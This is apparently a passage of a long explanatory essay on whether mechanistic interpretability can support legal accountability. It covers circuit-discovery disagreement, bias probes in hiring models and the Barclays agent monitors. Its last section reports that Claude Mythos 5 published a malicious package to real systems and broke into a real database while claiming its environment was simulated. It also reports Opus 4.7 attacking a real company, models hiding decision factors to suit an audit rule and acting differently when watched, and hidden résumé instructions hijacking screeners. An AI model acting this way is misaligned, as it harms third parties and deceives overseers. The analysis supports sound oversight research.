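A company that can't rely on a model's own explanation of its decisions could commission a circuit analysis and file the result with a regulator. The filing would be worth little if an opposing expert repeated the analysis and found a circuit that supported a different explanation. In August 2026, Mahale measured how often that would happen by running one tool on one model thousands of times with different settings, all of which a competent analyst could defend.

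### Turning circuits into statements

The study used GPT-2 small and the task of finishing a sentence with "Mary" when "John" has already appeared twice. Mahale took every setting from a published implementation. The settings cover seven choices:

| Choice | What it decides | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery objective | What the algorithm measures when it scores an edge | 7 |
| Ablation method | What replaces the activations outside the circuit | 7 |
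| Altered prompts | Where the replacement activations come from | 4 |
| Metric | How the analyst judges whether a circuit is good enough | 4 |
| Threshold | How good is good enough | 3 |
| Prompt variant | Which version of the sentences the model reads | 2 |
| Seed | Which sentences the analyst happens to sample | 5 |

Two of the ablation methods don't use altered prompts, so there were 18,480 combinations, or "specifications". Every run with one discovery objective crashed because of a fault in the software library, which left 15,840. In more than half of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit and a claim about it.

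A fixed computer program turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a provider could file under Annex IV of the AI Act. In the main analysis, the statement described the circuit's location (mostly in the early, middle or late layers) and its size (few, a moderate number or many components). A language model could have written more natural statements, but its variability would have added to the disagreement. Mahale also registered the analysis plan before the main runs and drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome.

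### Flip rate and modal share

The study sums up the disagreement in two numbers. The flip rate F is the probability that two specifications picked at random lead to different statements. If N is the number of specifications and n_c is the number that lead to statement c, then:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The modal share is the proportion of specifications that lead to the most common statement.

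Suppose ten analysts examine the same system, and five file one statement, three file another and two file a third. The sum is 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28, and N(N − 1) is 90, so the flip rate is 1 − 28/90, or about 0.69. The modal share is 0.5. Mahale proposes counting a claim as fit for filing only if its modal share reaches a level fixed in advance. The most lenient level in the study was 80%, or eight of the ten analysts.

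For GPT-2 small, the statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, at 41.1%, placed the behaviour mostly in the early layers and in many components. The next most common, at 28.5%, placed it mostly in the late layers and in few components. These two statements contradict each other, although both describe the same model doing the same task. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of the edges that appeared in at least one of the two.

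Standardising the metric would reduce disagreement the most, but 59.4% of pairs would still differ. Standardising any other single choice would leave the figure above 70%. Mahale also tried a much simpler statement for the person affected by a decision, with only two possible versions that name a part of the input. That statement still differed in 39.5% of pairs.

### Ten edges or ten thousand

Much of the disagreement is related to circuit size. The model has 32,491 edges. A third of the circuits had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000, so their descriptions were likely to differ. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell, but two analysts would still contradict each other in 27.5% of cases. The flip rate for random sets of edges of the same sizes was 42.3%, so the discovered circuits do contain information about the model.

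Analysts in this study didn't choose circuit size directly. It followed from their other settings, so one could end up with a circuit of 10 edges and another with 10,000. I would still expect a competent analyst to notice a problem, because the smallest circuits got only about 51% of the examples right, roughly what guessing between the two names would achieve. One of the four metrics measures how much the model loses without the circuit. Almost every case produced an accepted circuit under that metric, and these circuits made up over half of the final pool. Admitting only circuits that can do the task on their own would exclude many of them and could lower the flip rate considerably.

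The study also has a single author and covers one model and one task. Mahale planned to replicate it on Pythia-160m, another small model, but had not yet done so. The circuits consist of attention heads and MLPs and describe a whole task, so the figures don't carry over to attribution graphs of single answers, such as those for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nobody has done a comparable study of such graphs.

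### Several circuits that all fit

Two analysts might still find different circuits with better software, because a network can contain several circuits that pass the same tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data can determine a single value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether circuits are identifiable in this sense, using networks small enough to check every possibility.

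One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "one but not both", the same rule as the invented lender's network. They found 85 different circuits inside it that each computed the rule perfectly on its own. When they interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, they found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

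As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of valid interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training a network to compute several rules at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four rules.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux and colleagues, gives a simpler example, which we can adapt to a lender. Suppose a network copies the entry "missed a payment" into two neurons, A and B, and refuses the application if either is active. Either neuron alone reproduces every decision. The two candidate circuits are equally small, so an analyst can't choose between them by picking the simpler one.

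A different experiment can tell the circuits apart. If an analyst forces A on for an applicant who never missed a payment, the network refuses. The circuit with only B wrongly predicts an approval, because it leaves out A. Forcing B on rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both neurons. Analysts can therefore sometimes disagree because they have not yet done enough experiments. In a large network, it is hard to know which experiments to do, since the two routes may be active in different situations.

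### Two perfect circuits in GPT-2

Toy networks could be a special case. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for competing circuits in GPT-2 on the names task. They found one circuit by optimisation, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. Each circuit got every example right with all other edges set to zero. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96.

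They repeated the search 20 times. The circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them, while 7,382 appeared in at least one. The penalty was not the main reason for the small overlap, since runs that differed only in their random starting points still shared just 20 edges.

Chen and colleagues conclude that these circuits are meaningful, but that none is "the" mechanism for the task. They also argue mathematically that this should be common, because the number of possible circuits grows so fast with a model's size that many different sets of edges will add up to nearly the same output.

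I'm less sure that every circuit found this way describes something the model does. The most extreme circuit has only three edges and gets 86.7% of the examples right. It passes the words through the first MLP to attention head 7 in layer 10, and from there to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a negative name mover, which normally lowers the logit of "Mary".

The three-edge circuit cuts off the inputs that direct the head's attention. The head then probably attends to all the words about equally, which would lower "John" twice and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" ahead. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by a method that the intact model doesn't use. An expert who presented it in court would be giving a short explanation that was accurate on most examples but wrong about the procedure "actually applied".

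### Scores that depend on the test

Faithfulness scores also depend on the settings, so comparing them may not settle such disputes. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had tested their circuits in the same way. They retested the circuit of Wang and colleagues, which originally reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference. Its score could rise above 100% or fall below zero, depending on whether they ablated components or edges, which replacement values they used, and whether they distinguished between positions in the sentence.

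Even the order of the arithmetic can affect the score. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Adding each set of logit differences first, then dividing the circuit's total by the model's, gives 5/5, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Scores for individual prompts varied even more, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent.

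Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that most of these extreme scores are harmless. The score divides by the size of the model's own response, so it can become very large when that response is weak, even if the circuit is reasonable. This is reassuring about circuits in general but less so for accountability, because a weak response means the decision between two outcomes was close, and people often dispute close decisions.

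Some of the variation arises because analysts are asking different questions. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose program they knew because a compiler had written its weights. One connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activations with those from another input therefore changes nothing, and the connection appears unnecessary. Setting them to zero destroys the position information, and the connection appears essential. Both results are correct. Similarly, analysts who use zero ablation in the names task are studying how the model produces a name at all, while those who replace activations with averages from similar sentences are studying how it picks the right one.

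A court could settle this part of the disagreement before anyone runs an analysis, by fixing the question the analysis must answer. CK wanted to know why the system rated her creditworthiness as insufficient rather than sufficient, and did not need to know how it produced a rating at all. Some ablation methods are not defensible for answering that narrower question.

### Findings in untrained networks

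Two analysts may agree on an explanation that reveals nothing about what the network learned. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Their probes used activations from BERT, an older language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer. But they also did well on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and a statistical test could not distinguish the trained model from the random ones at any layer.

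The researchers got a more positive result when they trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. Much of the information was already present in the vectors for the place names, before any layer had processed them. But in the final layers, the probes did clearly better on the trained model than on versions in which those layers had random weights, so training had added something there.

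The same comparison works for circuits. An analyst applies the method to B random networks and counts how many, k, score at least as well as the real one. The p-value, which is the probability of such a good result if training made no difference, is then:

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks does as well, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. This test takes little enough work to require of any expert. It would catch an explanation that the method produces for every network, but it can't distinguish between two circuits that both pass.

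### Different circuits, same computation

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give the most direct reply to Mahale, arguing that circuits can look different while computing the same thing. They had five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, continue repeated sequences of random words, much like those researchers use to test for induction heads. They ran ACDC separately on common words, rarer words and a mixture, and obtained 75 circuits.

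Makou and colleagues found evidence against a special mechanism for rare words, even though the circuits for those words were larger and had different edges. Each circuit worked about as well on the other kinds of words. The edges that most circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The researchers also swapped internal activations between common and rare words and found them interchangeable.

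To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. The tests correctly showed that the models used different mechanisms for the two rules. This makes the negative result for rare words much more convincing, although it covers only differences between components, not between features inside a component.

Mahale anticipated this objection and checked whether the circuits in the study gave the same answers. Two circuits agreed on about 60% of examples, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.015. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement, so on this evidence the circuits were not interchangeable.

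Kappa can be misleading for good circuits, though. Two students who each get 95% of a test right, and make their mistakes independently, will agree on about 90% of the questions but have a kappa of zero. The largest circuits in the study were similar, with 95% accuracy and 92% agreement. The low kappa is a more serious problem for the small circuits, but their accuracy was already close to chance.

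The two studies can be reconciled because they varied different things. Makou and colleagues kept the algorithm, the ablation method and the measure of success the same for all circuits of a given model, and changed only the words. Mahale changed all of these. Together, the studies suggest that analysts can find a common core if they follow the same procedure, but often won't if their procedures differ. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis and keeping only the edges that appear in most runs, which should help when analysts follow the same procedure.

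It would also help to file statements about what a circuit computes rather than where it is. The statement "The model avoids the name it has already seen twice" could be true of two circuits in different layers. A statement that the behaviour lies "mostly in the early layers" would not help CK even if every analyst agreed on it.

Sometimes the circuits really do differ. Wu and colleagues compared the circuits that GPT-2 small used to match a verb to its subject in individual sentences. The circuits fell into two groups, depending on how the sentence was built, with almost no overlap between the groups. Training models to use fewer connections did not reliably fix this. An authority that wants to know how a system behaves in general can't test every wording. The problem is smaller for someone who disputes one decision, because the analyst can use the known wording.

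### Proofs about circuits

Another response is to prove that a circuit has certain properties. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a verifier, a program that can prove a bound for every input in a region, not only for the inputs tested. They use it to check that the circuit's output stays close to the network's even if the input changes slightly.

They tried this on four small image models, including one that reads handwritten digits and one that recognises traffic signs. Ordinary circuits, which they had checked only on sample images, kept this property in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. The new method achieved 100% with circuits only slightly larger, but on one set of photographs it took about 50 minutes per circuit, compared with a quarter of a second for the ordinary method. Verifiers can't yet handle the large models that most people use.

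A proof of this kind helps meet the first requirement, that an explanation match the computation, but it doesn't show that the circuit is unique. In a toy example from the same paper, the output always equals the second input, x₂. One circuit copies x₂ directly. Another checks whether exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is true, then combines the result with x₁, which also gives x₂ in every case. Both circuits match the network perfectly, so a verifier would approve both.

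*Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses reproducibility more directly. Its method guarantees that a circuit stays the same under a limited number of changes to the set of examples, and it abstains on components it can't certify. The resulting circuits were also smaller and worked better on unfamiliar data. But the choice of sample sentences hardly mattered in Mahale's study, where keeping them fixed lowered the flip rate only from 73.2% to 73.1%. The guarantee covers a real source of disagreement, but most of the disagreement in that study had a different cause.

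### Rules for analysts

Researchers could also agree on how to do the analysis. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached opposite conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare. A court that had heard only the first two studies would have had no good way to choose between them.

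Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts and criticism of published work at any time, and gradually turn the lessons into guidelines. Their early examples of guidelines include testing a method on random networks, evaluating it on randomly chosen data, and reporting cases where it fails. They compare this to medicine and biology, which have long had standards for grading and reporting studies. The guidelines don't exist yet, and Lan and colleagues warn against trusting an audit system before anyone has tried it in practice.

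Such rules could prescribe one value for each of Mahale's seven choices. Analysts would then agree almost automatically, but only because they had all made the same assumptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that a circuit depends on the analyst's procedure as well as on the model, and a prescribed procedure would hide that dependence.

Mahale proposes something less rigid. Whoever files a claim would list every setting a competent analyst could defend, with a published source for each, run the analysis with each one, and report the share of runs that gave the most common answer. A regulator wouldn't need to decide which setting was correct, but it would have to check that the list was complete, because a company could improve its score by leaving out settings that led to a different answer.

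The modal share can also be high simply because the circuits are large. In Mahale's data, every circuit with 10,000 edges led to the same statement, but random sets of 10,000 edges also all led to a single statement, because a set that large touches every component in the model. An expert who reports that all the analyses agree should therefore also have to report how often random circuits agree.

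## Hiring and lending decisions made with language models

Employers use language models to screen job applications, and a rejected applicant may want to know whether her race or gender counted against her. This question is narrower than how the model reached its decision, so researchers can investigate it without finding a complete circuit. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) altered how models represent race and gender and checked whether the models' decisions changed.

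### The same résumé under different names

Karvonen and Marks took 111 real résumés from information technology workers and made versions of each with names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman. They asked models whether to interview each candidate. The versions were otherwise identical, so a consistent difference in interview rates had to come from the names and pronouns. Every prompt also included one of four instructions against discrimination.

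With a simple prompt, these instructions kept the average racial gap in interview rates to 2 percentage points or less in all four open models. The gap grew when the researchers added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and the culture description from the company's careers page. With Meta's description, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to almost 12 points. The commercial models in this test, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking the commercial models to write out their reasoning before answering largely removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to be highly selective.

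The gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were usually smaller. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the statements about diversity on Meta's careers page were responsible, but gaps of a similar size remained after they deleted those statements.

### Neutralising race and gender

To find out how the open models represented race, Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of short, invented scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit. At each layer, they did the following:

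1. They averaged the model's activations over the scenarios about Black people, and separately over those about White people.
2. They subtracted one average from the other, adjusted for how much each coordinate normally varies, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction u for race.
3. They measured how far along u each group's average lay and took the midpoint, b.
4. While the model processed a résumé, they moved the activations v at every token to that midpoint:

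v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Suppose the two averages lie at 1 and 3 along u, so b is 2. Activations at 1.1 and 2.8 both move to 2. Later layers can then no longer use this direction to tell the candidates apart, but everything at right angles to it stays the same. The researchers treated gender the same way.

The table shows the results with Meta's description, averaged over the four instructions. A positive gap means the model favoured Black or female candidates. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

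| Model | Race gap, before and after (points) | Gender gap, before and after (points) | Interview rate, before and after | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1, −0.5 | 0.3, −0.5 | 79.6%, 79.3% | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.3, 0.2 | 2.6, 0.7 | 53.5%, 67.0% | −3.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.8, 0.5 | 2.0, 1.1 | 83.1%, 86.7% | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6, −0.6 | 6.8, 2.4 | 39.7%, 32.9% | −0.1 |

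The racial gaps almost disappeared, and the models other than Gemma 3 12B lost little general knowledge. These results are averages, and there were some exceptions. For example, Gemma 3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points with one of the four instructions.

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but then one would expect the new rate to fall between the two groups' earlier rates. Gemma 3 12B selected 48.3% of White candidates and 58.6% of Black candidates before the intervention, and 67% of all candidates afterwards. Mistral's new rate was slightly below both groups' earlier rates. The intervention therefore seems to have affected more than the preference for one group. An applicant who gets an interview only after the intervention may originally have been rejected for a reason other than race. Moving activations along random directions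 in the same way would show how much of the change is unrelated to race.

### What the written reasons left out

None of the commercial models' explanations mentioned race or gender in the conditions where the gaps appeared. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed, and again found no mention of either.

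In one of these cases, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" because her skills from government work were transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mainly in government and the military. Each explanation is plausible on its own, so neither applicant could have discovered the inconsistency by reading only their own.

These commercial models are closed, so Karvonen and Marks could not test whether neutralising race inside them would have removed the gaps. The evidence about internal representations comes only from the four open models.

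### From a pattern to one rejection

The intervention is good evidence that the open models represented race and that this representation influenced their decisions. It is also fairly reproducible, because the directions come from simple averages and the code and data are public. But a gap of 12 points across 111 résumés doesn't show which applicants it affected, or what else counted for or against them.

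A full circuit for one rejection would have to show how the name activated a representation of race, and how the model combined that with the applicant's experience and education to reach "No". Karvonen and Marks made a first attempt at this by estimating which sparse autoencoder features most influenced the choice between "yes" and "no". Features related to race or gender seemed more common among the most influential ones in models that later turned out to be more biased. The researchers drew no firm conclusion, because they had tested few models and could have analysed the data in many ways.

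### Changing the details and asking again

The applicant's own case is easier to test from the outside. An expert can change the name on her résumé, run the model again and see whether the decision changes. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, turns this into an audit of every decision a system makes. If s(x) is a candidate's score, the audit calculates:

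Δ = s(x) − s(x₀)

Here x₀ is the same candidate with all protected attributes and their known proxies set to the values of the advantaged group. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and a candidate scores 58, but would score 66 with those values. Then Δ is −8, and the audit flags the decision because the outcome would have changed. A candidate whose score would rise from 20 to 28 has the same Δ, but would fail either way.

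Barach tested the method on Adult, a set of census records, and treated an income above $50,000 as passing the screening. Using the size of Δ to identify decisions that the protected attributes had changed gave an AUC of 0.963, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Flagging people by group membership gave 0.672. Reviewing the 5% of decisions that the audit ranked highest would find 55% of the people the attributes had harmed, compared with 6% for a review based on group membership.

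These figures are less impressive than they look, because Barach defines a biased decision as one that changes when the audit resets the attributes. The test therefore measures how well the size of a change predicts whether it crosses the pass mark. It doesn't show that the audit finds all discrimination, and Barach notes that the audit misses any proxy not on its list. Barach also used the method on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, but not on a language model that reads résumés.

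### Checking the reasons a model gives

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is risky for an auditor with a limited budget to start with the factors that the model rated as important. In the paper's framework, a model rates how much each factor influenced its answer, from 0 to 1. The auditor replaces one factor several times, measures the share of replacements that change the answer, and penalises the model by the squared difference between that share and its rating.

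Even an honest report gets a penalty, because a few tries give only a rough estimate. If replacing a factor changes the answer half the time and the auditor tries three replacements, an honest report of 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.5 × 0.5 / 3, or about 0.08. A factor that the auditor doesn't check adds no penalty. If the auditor checks mainly the factors that the model reports as important, the model gets the lowest penalty by reporting none. Checking some factors regardless of the report removes this incentive.

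Zhang and colleagues tested five commercial models on the choice between reporting honestly and saying nothing. When told the payoffs, the models almost always switched to whichever choice the audit rule rewarded. This doesn't show that models hide factors in ordinary use, where nobody offers them such payoffs. But an audit limited to a model's stated reasons can miss a factor even if the model has no strategy. The models that Karvonen and Marks tested never mentioned race, so such an audit would not have checked it.

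*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for unmentioned influences on language models' decisions in hiring, lending and university admissions. For lending, it uses 2,500 synthetic applications. The system proposes concepts that might influence decisions, tests them on more and more applications, and reports those that have a statistically significant effect but rarely appear in the model's reasoning. An auditor doesn't need to suspect a particular bias, but the search can find only concepts that the system proposes.

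Changing one factor at a time also misses factors that matter only in combination, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Suppose a model rejects anyone who has either a gap in employment or a foreign degree. If an applicant has both, changing only one still leaves her rejected, and an auditor would conclude that neither mattered. Testing every combination solves this, but only when there are few factors.

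### A test of the whole screening system

A model's hiring decision can depend on the format of the decision and the order of the résumés, as well as on names and qualifications. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four language models with 210 résumés for 14 jobs. They asked for the decision in six formats, including pass or fail, a numerical score, and a comparison of two candidates. Scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass or fail did. In comparisons, the model's choice depended significantly on which résumé came first, so an applicant could lose for a reason unrelated to the content of either résumé.

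Roy and colleagues found little or no bias from names associated with race or ethnicity, or from Indian surnames associated with protected castes. This doesn't show that the bias Karvonen and Marks found has gone away, because the studies used different prompts and résumés, and Karvonen and Marks also found little bias until they added details about the employer.

The screening systems were also easy to manipulate without safeguards. Instructions hidden in a résumé succeeded about 96% of the time, compared with less than 6% when the prompt clearly separated the résumé from the employer's instructions. Successful attacks could make the decision inconsistent with the stated reasons. An employer can detect this by comparing the model's outputs with the résumé, but Roy and colleagues note that the comparison doesn't show whether an explanation matches the model's internal computation.

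### Proxies that no single edit removes

An expert can test whether a suspected attribute affects a decision by editing it in the input and running the model again. This is enough when the question is only whether the outcome would differ, and the attribute appears in a few places that can be edited without changing the applicant's qualifications. Each version should run several times in case the model's answers vary. For a closed model, this may be the only available test unless the provider cooperates.

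It works less well when the attribute is spread across the application. A résumé without a name can still suggest the applicant's race through their college, clubs, address or writing style. Removing all of these would also remove information that an employer may legitimately consider.

Karvonen and Marks tested one such proxy. They removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network, using either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mainly White one (Georgetown or Emory). Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 3 12B favoured the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points. The choice of college therefore affected the results, but the models might have responded to prestige or something else about the colleges rather than race.

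The researchers then neutralised the race direction they had found in the invented scenarios. The gaps shrank to about 1 and 2 points and now favoured the mainly White colleges. This suggests that the models had treated the colleges at least partly as signs of race, which could matter in a discrimination complaint. An outside test could not have separated this explanation from the others as easily.

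The internal test has limits too. It removes only what the model represents along one direction, and that direction may include other differences between the two groups of scenarios. An investigator also has to suspect race before looking for its direction.

### Experiments at Barclays

Lenders are particularly interested in such methods because they often have to give reasons for refusing credit. *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024) was an early study of the use of these methods in financial services. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2025) describes several applications that two researchers at the British bank Barclays have since tried.

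Researchers demonstrated a warning system for biased language in loan files. They identified sparse autoencoder features that were strongly active on biased statements, then measured these features' share of all active features in five invented loan notes. The share was 36 to 41% in the three notes that linked risk to gender or single motherhood, which the system flagged, and 25 to 28% in the two neutral notes. This is a demonstration rather than a test, because five notes are too few to show how often the system would be wrong. The system also detects only biased wording in a file, not whether an attribute influenced a model's decision.

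In another experiment, Tatsat and Shater strengthened a credit-risk feature while a small Gemma model rated financial news. The number of "very positive" statements the model classified correctly rose from 654 to 953. The feature affected the ratings, but improving a model's answers is different from explaining them. Tatsat and Shater acknowledge that financial institutions do not yet use these methods widely.

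Their later work concerns AI agents, which use tools such as databases or trading systems to carry out tasks. In a second paper with the main title *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained simple classifiers on sparse autoencoder features to predict, just before each step, whether the agent needed a tool and how risky its next action would be. They used two open models and a public dataset from NVIDIA. In *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*, Mannix (2026) calls the system a "research setup".

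Classifiers trained directly on the models' activations made better predictions. Tatsat and Shater preferred the features because an auditor can see which ones triggered a warning. They removed the most important features only from the classifier's input, so the experiment explains the monitor's warning but not the agent's action. In *Beyond the black box*, notes on a talk by Tatsat, Bochman (2026) lists further limits: the methods are easier to use on open models, may cover only a few layers, and need someone to choose the warning thresholds.

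None of these experiments explains why a model refused a real applicant. Such monitors also may not detect an agent's next action at all. Fomin, David and LeVi tested three methods on three families of models in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, and reported that the readings described the situation rather than what the model was about to do. The Barclays classifiers may have the same problem. According to *Rogue AI agents and the call for white box monitoring*, they relied partly on features related to passwords and authentication, which could be active because a task involves passwords, whatever the agent does next.

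## Investigating a harmful run by Claude Mythos 5

The Barclays monitors are supposed to warn of an agent's harmful actions in advance, but in 2026 Anthropic had to explain a series of harmful actions that had already happened. During a security test, Claude Mythos 5 had to find hidden data in a fictional company's simulated network. It had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access. It published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and it entered a real security company's database. Throughout, it repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated.

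The transcript records almost 1,900 actions and the reasoning the model wrote between them, so there is little doubt about what it did. The reason it acted this way depends largely on whether it believed what it wrote. If it did, the misconfigured test was mostly to blame, but otherwise fixing the test would leave part of the cause in place.

### The account that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, treated the model's written reasoning as an accurate account of what it believed. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, because it didn't recognise the organisations that had certified the websites' identities and because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. The certificates and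 the date were genuine. Anthropic wrote that the model "believed" the package registry was part of the simulation. It criticised how far the model had gone, but considered this and two similar incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend.

By 31 August, Anthropic had listed "motivated reasoning" among the causes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Nine days later, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it withdrew its July reading. It now thought the model's reasoning had been biased towards concluding that it was in a simulation, and regretted making strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

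The July account was easy to understand and specific to this run, but nobody had tested whether it matched what the model computed. A sincere belief leads to predictions that researchers can check. A model that sincerely believed it was in a simulation should judge the same evidence similarly each time, and should change course when it concludes that a target may be real.

### The same evidence, piece by piece

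To check the first prediction, Anthropic showed each command result from the run, on its own, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly read new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three of its actions, or about 1%. In 72% of its actions it described the evidence as part of the simulation, and in 27% it did not address whether the evidence was real or simulated.

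The model was therefore able to interpret the evidence correctly. But the gap between 79% and 1% probably overstates the bias. The fresh copies were answering a direct question, which nobody had asked during the run. They also had not seen the instruction that there was no internet access. That instruction gave the model good reason, during the run, to think that what it saw was simulated.

Another of the incidents allows a fairer comparison, because the model had been considering the same question that the fresh copies had to answer. This unnamed research model spent about 50,000 tokens during its run on whether the internet it had reached was real. It took 31% of the evidence from that period as a sign that the internet was real, while fresh copies took 66% that way. The gap is smaller but still large.

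### Questions in the middle of the run

Anthropic also cut the Mythos 5 transcript off at many points and inserted a question, such as whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the package went online, even though signs that the internet was real had been accumulating.

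The share jumped back to about 40% after a compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long run with a summary. Summarising a run adds no evidence, so the answers must have depended on something else in the model's context.

The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question came as a private note that its operators supposedly would not read (27% of cases, compared with 13% normally). Anthropic regards this effect as small, but it suggests that the model was less open about possible harm when it expected people to read its answer.

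When the model admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and claimed that its surroundings were certainly simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less, without any new evidence.

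When two answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report of a belief. But the wording of the questions changed the answers, and an interrupted model may produce a view that played no part in its run. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found that models predict their own behaviour no better than another model does, which is a further reason for caution.

### Replaying the run with changes

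Researchers can use resampling to test what caused a harmful action, even if the model can't explain why it acted. They edit the transcript at a chosen point, let the model continue from there many times, and compare how often it takes the harmful action with and without the edit. This works like activation patching, except that the researchers change the model's input text instead of its activations.

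Anthropic first added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate details, just before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test network stayed at about 45%. In one replay, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

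This is the strongest evidence against the July account. If the model's belief that it was in a simulation had allowed it to go ahead, weakening that belief should have made it go ahead less often.

However, when the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never continued with its original plan. In 22% of these replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead. It seems to have treated its plan as permissible unless it was certain that the host was real.

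Another edit added a reminder that only the systems named in the model's task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, but in only 55%, 45% and 40% when one, two or three of its own turns came after the reminder. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects that it also contributed to the model's biased reading of evidence. The reminder gave no information about whether the internet was real, so the model's behaviour must have depended on more than its view of that question.

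The method can also show that similar actions had different causes. In another incident, the older model Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as its fictional target. It had recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. In replays, information about permission changed its behaviour much more than evidence that the company was real. Adding a record that showed a long-established business hardly changed how often it engaged with the company's systems (69% of replays before, 67% after). A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero.

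Replays can also correct conclusions drawn from a single run. The research model had stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name, and in July Anthropic had cautiously taken this as a sign that more advanced models respond better. When the researchers replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have a 0.945²⁰, or about 32%, chance of still attacking after 200 actions. If the decisions depend on one another, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

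Resampling has its own weaknesses. Each replay starts from a transcript in which the model has already decided what to do, and another Claude model invents the results of its commands. AI graders classified the outcomes, and the researchers could not check all the classifications by hand. They trust differences between conditions more than any single percentage.

### Reading the activations

The remaining possibility was that the model represented its surroundings as real while writing that they were simulated. Anthropic looked for this with two tools that read activations:

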